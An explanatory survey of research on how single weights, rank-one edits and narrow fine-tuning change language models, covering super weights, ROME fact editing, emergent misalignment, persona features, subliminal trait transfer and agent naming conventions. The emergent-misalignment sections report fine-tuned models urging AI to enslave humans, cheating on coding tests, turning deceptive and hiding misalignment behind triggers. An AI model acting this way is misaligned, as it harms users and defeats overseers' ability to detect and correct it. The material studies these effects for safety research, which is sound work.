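During training, all the weights change together, so it is hard to tell how far the effect of any one change spreads. Once the model is trained, researchers can make one change and hold everything else fixed. In one such experiment, removing a single weight ruined almost everything the model wrote. In another, researchers tried to change only one fact by altering about ten million weights.

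### One weight among seven billion

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to write gibberish. The table shows its average accuracy on seven standard tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

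| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without the one weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

Some of those 7,000 weights are larger than the one that matters, so one can't find it by size. Yu and colleagues look at activations instead. A neuron layer's contribution to one number in the residual stream is the sum of every neuron's activation times its weight for that number. If one activation and one weight are both far larger than the rest, their product makes up nearly the whole sum. Yu and colleagues therefore use a single prompt to find a layer where one neuron's activation and one number in the output both spike, and identify the weight that connects them. They then remove that weight and repeat the search until the largest activations have mostly gone.

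In Llama-7B, this "super weight" connects neuron 7,003 in layer 2 to number 3,968 in the residual stream. The other models examined have between one and six super weights, all leading out of a neuron layer and most early in the model. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions did not change where its super weights are.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models, and perplexity rose at least 370-fold in each. Removing the two largest weights from each of five other models had no effect, but a super weight need not be among the largest, so their conclusion that some models have no super weights doesn't follow. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* similarly reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in mixture-of-experts models.

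### How one weight affects every later layer

The super weight multiplies an activation that is already large, and the layer adds the enormous product to the residual stream, so every later layer receives it too. In Llama-7B, it keeps the same position and size after layer 2, whatever the prompt. (Such activations can also shrink suddenly at a later layer, which Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, trace to a property of that layer's weights.)

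Removing the super weight made this activation 75% smaller. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but left the weight at zero, average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering 42% of the loss. More than half of the loss must therefore have another cause, possibly the weight's smaller contributions at other positions in the text.

Without the super weight, Llama-7B gives much more probability to words and punctuation that carry little meaning. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, and that of a comma rose about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most probable next word was "the", at 9%. Like the ablations of the chip's transistors, these results describe what goes wrong without the weight but don't establish what it contributes in the intact model.

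The importance of a single weight also depends partly on the residual stream's coordinates, which have no special status. If the coordinates were rotated, the neuron would make the same contribution through many moderate weights. Removing any one of them would do little harm, but the neuron's contribution as a whole would matter as much as before. Engineers already use rotations to remove extreme activations when they compress models.

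Important weights can be poor places to make corrections. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on multiple-choice questions while changing only its largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, which is chance. In a single run, changing 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64%. OLMo-1B has only two super weights on Yu and colleagues' list, so this result is mostly about large weights in general. Subramanian and colleagues think the loss curves unusually sharply at super weights, which can make an ordinary step too large, as in the two-weight network.

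### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted the opposite of a super weight, a change that affects one fact and nothing else. They first used a method called causal tracing to find out where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and record the activations.
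2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activations at one position and layer. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the answer those activations carry.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the neuron layers' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that neuron layers in the middle of the model add facts about the subject as soon as its name is complete, and that attention later copies what is needed to the end of the prompt.

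These averages point to a range of layers. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post about the method, notes that the tracing restored ten layers at a time, so it couldn't isolate a single layer.

### Writing a new fact

Meng and colleagues then edited a single layer in that range. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the layer's outgoing weights as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the end of a subject's name are the key, *k*, and the layer's contribution to the residual stream is the value, *v*. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME does the following:

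1. **Find the key.** It runs about 50 short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the neurons' activations at the last token.
2. **Find the new value.** It searches for a contribution that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
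3. **Change the weights.** It replaces the weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. The new weights map the key exactly to the new value. The added matrix has rank one, so each entry is one number for the receiving end of the connection times one number for the sending end. A gradient step for one token has the same form, with *u* equal to *k*. In GPT-2 XL, editing one fact changes all ten million weights in the matrix, and 8,000 numbers determine those changes.

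To see what C does, suppose a layer has two neurons and three landmarks produce the keys below. If the edit used *k* in place of *u*, it would also move the layer's output towards Rome for any landmark with a similar key.

| Landmark | Key | Share of the edit it receives, using *k* | Share using *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Louvre | (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | −17% |
| Notre-Dame | (0.8, 0.6) | 80% | 22% |

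Using *u* minimizes the total squared side effect on the other two. It can't make both side effects zero, because three keys can't be independent in a layer with only two neurons. A real layer has thousands of neurons but must respond to far more subjects than that.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts that they compiled for the purpose. The results for GPT-2 XL come from 7,500 separate edits:

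| Score | What counts as success | Unedited | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The new answer is more probable than the old one | 22.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | The same, with the prompt reworded | 24.7% | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| Neighbourhood | For similar subjects, the old answer is still more probable | 78.1% | 75.4% | 40.4% |

These scores only compare two answers. An edited model that gave "Rome" 2% and "Paris" 1% would pass. With ROME, the new answer led by much more, an average of 98 percentage points on the original prompts and 63 on reworded ones.

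Other tests showed some damage from single edits. Fifteen volunteers judged text from models edited with ROME more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models trained with a cautious form of fine-tuning. Edited models also invented supporting details. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" may still leave the tower out when asked for Rome's landmarks, and Meng and colleagues say that changing the reverse association takes a second edit.

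### What else should change

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, the nearest big river is the Tiber, and Paris is without its best-known landmark. The tower's height and designer should stay the same. Some consequences are unclear even to a person, because the edit doesn't specify whether the tower was moved to Rome or originally built there.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), from Mor Geva's group in Tel Aviv, introduced a benchmark for such consequences, which it calls ripple effects. The researchers edited recent facts and invented ones, and asked roughly 19 to 27 further questions per edit. They counted only edits that worked and questions the model could answer before the edit. The examples below apply the benchmark's categories to the Eiffel Tower, and the scores are for ROME on GPT-2 XL.

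| What the question tests | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | 26.5% |
| Combination with facts about the new answer | Which river runs through the city where it stands? | 37.9% |
| Reaching the subject indirectly | In which city is the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Who designed it? | 37.6% |

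ROME and two other editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across models. They did well when the question used another name for the subject, such as "La Tour Eiffel", with at least 87% in every setting. (The remaining category covers relations with several right answers. For instance, adding a sibling shouldn't erase the existing ones.)

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the edit should have left those answers alone. The damage falls largely on the edited subject, which explains how ROME could score 75% on Meng and colleagues' neighbourhood test of *other* subjects. This fits the mechanism. When the subject comes first in a sentence, the edited layer processes its name before the rest of the question, so it adds the same value whether the question is about location or design. The edit can also fail to apply when it should, because an indirect question may never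 mention "Eiffel Tower" and so may not trigger the edited lookup.

Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from ROME for each of three models. Only 20 to 27% repeated the original answer. In the rest, the model gave a new wrong answer, unrelated text or something like "unknown". Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently, presumably because more facts depend on them. On tests of logical consequences, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

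A much simpler method is to leave the weights alone and begin the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. Its accuracy was 29 points higher than ROME's on LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX. This correction affects only one instance of the model, but all the layers in that instance can use the sentence to compute the answer.

It is hard to know which facts to check after an edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes side effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations, much like the overlapping keys in the table of landmarks. Facts that overlap inside a model may seem unrelated to a person. The benchmark only tests facts within two steps of the edited one, so it would miss a change to a remote fact, such as the population of Poland after an edit to the capital of France.

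### Many edits in a row

Side effects can accumulate. Suppose we edit the value for the Eiffel Tower in the two-neuron layer and then the value for the Louvre, again using C. The second edit shifts the value for the Eiffel Tower by 23% of the change made for the Louvre, so the first edit is no longer exact. We could make both edits exact by calculating them together, but the value for Notre-Dame would then change more.

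*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared batch and sequential editing on Llama 3 8B with 10,000 edits. Batch editing remained effective, while the best sequential methods fell far behind. The paper proposes a sequential method that gives exactly the same model as batch editing at every step. If it does, much of the damage from sequential editing comes from calculating each edit without accounting for the earlier ones, and less from the number of facts.

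Far fewer edits can also cause trouble, especially when they concern the same subject. The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) is designed for such edits, but its overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. Other 2026 papers, including *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, still treat collapse and ripple effects as problems to solve.

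Some reported successes may also be overstated. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), a widely used test gives the model the correct answer's tokens while scoring it. If the answer is "New York City", for example, the model only has to predict "York" after receiving "New". The paper instead tests edited models by having them write their answers freely, after 1, 10 and 100 edits.

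### Where a fact is and where to change it

ROME seemed to confirm causal tracing, because tracing pointed to the middle layers and edits there generalised best on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing also identifies the best layer to edit for individual facts. If so, the best layer should differ between a fact that tracing finds in layer 5 and one it finds in layer 17.

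"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and tried to overwrite each one at nine layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the range of layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing found more information. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

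Most of the 94.7% probably comes from failed edits at the last layer, because edits succeeded almost completely at every other layer tested. That left little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with reworded prompts, similar subjects, another model, another dataset and other editing methods. They also tried other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, because its location might matter more for those edits. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing.

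Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. Since the residual stream sums the layers' outputs, an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers add, so a successful edit doesn't reveal which layer stored the fact. But this explanation is incomplete, because later layers depend on earlier ones and engineers can't freely swap layers without damaging the model.

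A successful edit is weak evidence that a function is located where the edit was made. Many studies support a claim about location by changing a part and observing the expected effect, but this shows only that the part can influence the behaviour. To show that the part normally produces the behaviour, researchers would also have to test other parts and find that the same kind of change fails there.

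Causal tracing may still correctly show where a model carries information, and Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the importance of the last token of the subject. But locating a fact first apparently does little to help someone edit it, though they tested only short factual sentences in English and models of up to six billion weights. Some researchers no longer locate a fact before editing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, uses ROME to edit moral judgements at a software library's default layer, without tracing.

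An edit is easier to locate than a fact the model learned in training. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to identify the layer edited with ROME from the rank-one pattern the edit leaves in the weights. Ordinary training leaves no such pattern, because it builds up each fact over many small steps that also serve other purposes. Fine-tuning works through similar steps and can change weights throughout the model, so training on even a narrow set of examples can change behaviour that those examples don't cover.

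## Narrow training that changes a model's general behaviour

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. "Emergent" means that the behaviour was unexpected and appears mainly in more capable models.

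### Insecure code and harmful advice

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is the longer version of the study, published in *Nature*. It describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every response was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its outputs also included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and illegal advice.

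They measured this by sampling many answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and having GPT-4o rate how harmful each answer was. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

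- **Secure code.** Models trained in the same way on code without flaws did not become misaligned.
- **Insecure code on request.** Nor did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class.
- **Jailbreak training.** Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them, but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests.

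The second control is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalises from the intent the answers imply, which is malicious only if the user didn't ask for the flaws. The third control suggests that the model did not simply lose its safety training. The effect also appeared in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had never had safety training.

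The format of a question also affects how misaligned a model's answers are. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil. These sequences often contained numbers like 666. (A later section covers models that pass on traits through less obvious numbers.) The fine-tuned model was most misaligned when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in a Python template also raised their rates of misaligned answers, even in models that had seemed unaffected.

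### One added direction

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change in a model that would produce the effect. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions for extreme sports, using low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a second matrix, built from far fewer numbers. In a rank-one adapter, as in a ROME edit, two lists of numbers determine the whole added matrix. The new weights are

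W′ = W + s · b aᵀ

where *a* and *b* are the two lists and *s* is a fixed scale.

Such an adapter behaves like one extra neuron, with *a* as its incoming weights and *b* as its outgoing weights, but without the usual rule for negative sums. Its effect need not be small. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which uses the same setup, uses a scaling factor of 256 for its rank-one adapter, compared with 64 for a rank-32 adapter.

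*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner's team found up to 40% misaligned answers in models with 14 billion weights, while 99% of answers remained coherent. The effect also appeared in models with 0.5 billion weights, and with a single rank-one adapter on one weight matrix.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues then subtracted a model's average activations during aligned answers from its average activations during misaligned ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction to an ordinary model's activations, a technique called steering, made the model misaligned. Removing it from misaligned models made them more aligned, even when they had been trained on different data.

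This suggested that many kinds of bad training data lead to the same internal change. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this holds only for similar kinds of data. They measured how closely two directions agree on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. They then removed each direction from the model trained on medical advice:

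| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| The one from insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing the wrong direction more than tripled the rate. The shared direction may therefore reflect the advice format as well as the harm. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

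Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that produce such directions. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on the medical, financial and sports data. For each version, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations in the misaligned direction. Out of 368 heads, three were among the top five in all three versions. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model:

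| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

So a few heads account for much of the effect in the financial and sports versions, but less of it in the medical version. This test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three datasets consist of advice, so given Li and colleagues' results, we can't assume that the same heads matter for insecure code.

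### Persona features

Researchers can compute a direction from two sets of answers without knowing what it represents. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to try to find out. They first showed that GPT-4o also becomes misaligned when trained on wrong advice about health, law, cars and five other subjects. They then ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their activation rose after this training. When they steered the original model with the top 1,000, they found ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

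The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. An increase in this feature alone distinguished every misaligned model examined from the aligned ones.

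Wang and colleagues also reversed the change with very little training. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, though the paper gives 120), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. However, the health advice corrected the model's general behaviour more fully than its habit of writing insecure code, which remained more common than in the model fine-tuned on secure code.

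The quick recovery may also be incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported in 2026 that some interventions only hide emergent misalignment, which reappears when a prompt contains the right trigger.

### Why the change is general

One of the two most discussed explanations is that training reaches the general change more easily than the narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued this in 2026 on the grounds that the general solution is more efficient and more stable.

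A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad answers is

f = 3g + cm

where m is 1 for questions about code and 0 for all others. The weight g affects every question, and c affects only those about code. The factor of 3 means that the model already has a strong general route to bad answers. Both weights start at zero, and training on code pushes f towards 1. The gradient for g is always three times the gradient for c, so with small steps g ends at 0.3 and c at 0.1.

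| Solution | g | c | f on code | f on other questions | Size of the change, √(g² + c²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one training finds | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Fully narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the narrow one requires a change three times as large. Nothing in the data favours the narrow solution, because all the examples are about code. Weight decay favoured rotation over memorisation in the modular addition network for a similar reason.

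The other explanation is that the model reuses a character it learned in pretraining, its original training on a large body of text. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. They think fine-tuning strengthens the malicious ones because they make the bad answers in the training data more likely, and the model then shows their other behaviour too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that a model trained without those stories would avoid becoming misaligned.

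These explanations are compatible. In the example, the factor of 3 could be such a character, and without it the general solution would have less of an advantage. But they emphasise different causes, and some evidence favours one over the other.

The control in which users requested the insecure code supports the idea that the model learns a character. Both datasets contained the same flawed code, so an account based only on ease of learning would need a further reason why requesting the flaws made the model less likely to learn the general solution. The character account explains this directly, since a helpful teacher might write insecure code for a class.

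Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some support for the first explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules, hoping that some would lead to a narrower solution. None produced a clearly better-aligned model with a similar or lower training loss. We would expect this if the general solution is much easier to reach, but a narrow one could exist that these schedules did not find.

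Li and colleagues argue against the character account. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the training data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told four original models to act evil, without fine-tuning them, the average correlation was only −0.08.

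This is good evidence against the model switching completely to an evil character. It is weaker evidence against a character that is more active on some prompts than others, which would be consistent with Wang and colleagues' features. The average for the models told to act evil also covers a wide range, from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another.

The different ways models misbehave are also easier to explain by several characters or directions than by one. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models that misbehaved at almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. The researchers consider the question still open because supporters of each explanation have used different models,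 data and training methods.

### Low rates, incoherent answers and different models

Some researchers doubt that the effect is as large or as general as the first results suggested. The headline rates come from a few questions chosen because they might elicit bad answers. Scores also depend on the judge. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which different judges or thresholds gave substantially different rates for the same answers. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6.

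A misaligned-answer rate of a few percent is not enough to show that a model has picked up malicious intent from its training data. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on unusual but harmless preferences also produced some misaligned answers, at a rate of 5.88% for aesthetic preferences and 4.52% for scatological ones. The rate in an earlier study that used insecure code was 4.01%.

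Fine-tuning can also damage a model so that it writes nonsense. A judge may call some of this nonsense harmful, so most studies exclude incoherent answers. The exclusion matters most for data written by people. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several such datasets, misalignment and incoherence rose together, and the misalignment rate was below 1% in models that stayed coherent. However, Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on real answers to chemistry questions, and training on the most downvoted answers produced more of it.

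Turner's models were 99% coherent, so incoherence can't explain all the results. Domingues and colleagues compared most of their fine-tuned models with models trained on good answers to the same prompts. They used 3,202 test items and left out those in the same domain as the training data. The models trained on good answers showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the test prompts alone did not cause it. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

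It is harder to explain why results differ between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, but Turner's team found the effect in much smaller models. Their use of advice data may explain part of the difference, since it generally has a stronger effect than insecure code.

The studies also differ on whether stopping training early helps. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping before then preserved over 90% of their performance on that task. Betley and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B learned to write insecure code before it became clearly misaligned, but its coding performance kept improving afterwards, so they doubted that early stopping was a simple solution.

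### What researchers could have foreseen

None of these studies predicted emergent misalignment from a model's internals before anyone had seen it. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident and were surprised by it. Researchers found the shared direction later, and they needed misaligned answers to calculate it. The search for persona features also began with a known behaviour and prompts that elicited it.

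Once researchers had identified the toxic persona feature, they could sometimes use it to detect a problem that the usual test missed. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones, the feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, although the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise only at higher shares, such as 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

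Wang and colleagues also tried ranking features without the misalignment test, by looking only at which ones became more active on the training data. The toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still in the top 100. Someone who read through those 100 features before testing the model might have become suspicious. However, the researchers did not find out whether they could identify which features cause bad behaviour without knowing what behaviour to test for.

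Other methods start from the original model. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions calculated from a description of a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to use them to flag training examples likely to change a model's character, including some that ordinary content filters miss. This could give a warning before training, but only about traits somebody has thought to describe.

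Li and colleagues also measured their distances in the model before fine-tuning, and these distances indicate which prompts the training will affect most. But the correlation of −0.73 overstates how well they could have predicted individual answers in advance, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the researchers chose the best layer after seeing the results. The distances also failed to predict how the answers would change when the researchers added random tokens to a prompt. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations to predict scores for individual questions, and accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation, but they fitted these predictions to the scores of models that were already misaligned.

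A researcher could in principle use the neural tangent kernel to calculate how a small training step on insecure code would change the probability of any answer to any question. But to discover emergent misalignment this way, they would first have had to think of checking a question unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

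## Many copies of one model acting together

The last section covered models that people had fine-tuned on chosen examples. A model can also pick up behaviour from other models, or behave differently because of them. Developers now run many instances of a model as agents, which a program prompts repeatedly to make decisions. These agents often exchange messages, forming a system in which each node is a running model.

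Copies of one model share all their weights but not their activations or their context, the text that each has received so far. A change in one copy can reach the others in three ways:

- **Averaged gradients.** In a large training run, many copies process different examples at the same time. The training program averages their gradients and takes the same step in every copy, so the copies stay identical. With 1,000 copies, each one's examples supply a thousandth of the step, but every copy receives the whole step.
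- **Messages or shared memory.** An agent can write something that other agents read. This changes their contexts but not their weights.
- **Training on outputs.** Developers can train one model on text that another has written, which changes the second model's weights.

The first way is equivalent to training a single model on all the examples, so it raises no new questions. The other two can have surprising effects.

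### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it is more likely to say "cat". Unlike the 666s in Betley and colleagues' number data, these numbers have no obvious connection to the trait.

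The effect requires that teacher and student come from the same base model. A short argument about gradients suggests why. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student that has taken one small training step, d, towards some trait. Let g be the gradient of the output on an unrelated input. On that input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about the dot product g · d. If the student takes a small step to imitate the teacher, its weights change by

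η(g · d)g

The dot product of this step with the teacher's direction d is η(g · d)². This can't be negative, so whatever the input, the student either moves towards the trait or doesn't move. If the student started from different weights, the two gradients in this product would differ, and the result could be positive, negative or zero.

Network A from the first section shows the effect on a small scale. The earlier training step raised its output from 4 to 4.080 on (1, 0) and from 2 to 2.02 on (0, 1). The updated network is the teacher, and we train three students to output 2.02 on (0, 1), without using (1, 0). All three start with the same outputs as the original network A on both inputs. The third has two hidden nodes, one for each input.

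| Student's starting weights | Output on (0, 1) after training | Output on (1, 0) after training |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, like the teacher | 2.02 | 4.008 |
| Network C | 2.02 | 4.032 |
| Separate hidden nodes | 2.02 | 4.000 |

The first student picks up about a tenth of the teacher's change. The third picks up none, because the two inputs share no weights. Network C picks up even more than the first student, so different starting weights don't always block the transfer. The transfer depends on whether the student connects the two inputs in much the way the teacher does. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the link between a preference and a pattern of numbers is essentially arbitrary, so two large networks are unlikely to share it unless they started out alike.

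The argument covers only one training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that in a small network trained on handwritten digits, the imitation gradient stayed weakly aligned with the trait throughout training, and that this alignment helped cause the transfer.

In language models, however, the argument can't be the whole explanation. It assumes plain gradient steps on all the weights, and the effect seems to vanish under those conditions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three models and found no transfer when it trained all the weights. It also found none with plain gradient descent, even when the loss fell as low as it did with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with low-rank adapters, and mainly at middle ranks.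 In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for wolves transferred best at rank 32, where the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training.

The effect also depends on context. Nief and colleagues had trained this student with Qwen's default instructions, which begin "You are Qwen". When they left these instructions out of the test, the rate dropped to 12.9%. Switching on the adapters only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. These results suggest that subliminal learning is too fragile to spread traits reliably among open models. Cloud and colleagues found it more consistently in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so we don't know whether the same limits apply there.

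It would also be hard to predict which trait a student will acquire. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student sometimes picks up a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. Someone who tested only for the teacher's favourite colour could miss a shift towards another colour.

### A naming game

Agents can also influence one another without any change to their weights. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of agents play a naming game. Most groups had 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, two random agents each chose one letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions. The prompt mentioned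 only one partner, so the agents had no information that they belonged to a group, and they got no reward for group-wide agreement.

All the groups nevertheless settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took at most 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Agreement spread from pair to pair because agents almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and usually switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch.

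The choice of letter was often far from random. In a simpler version of the experiment with only the letters Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time, but most groups settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how stable each convention was by adding committed agents, which always gave the other letter.

| Model | First choices of M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
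|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's agreed letter ranged from 2% to 67%, and 67% is a majority. Llama 3.1 groups needed none to switch from Q to M, because they drifted to M by themselves even when they started in full agreement on Q. The evidence of bias is weak for Claude, whose groups split 26 to 14, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Claude's groups were also equally hard to move from either letter.

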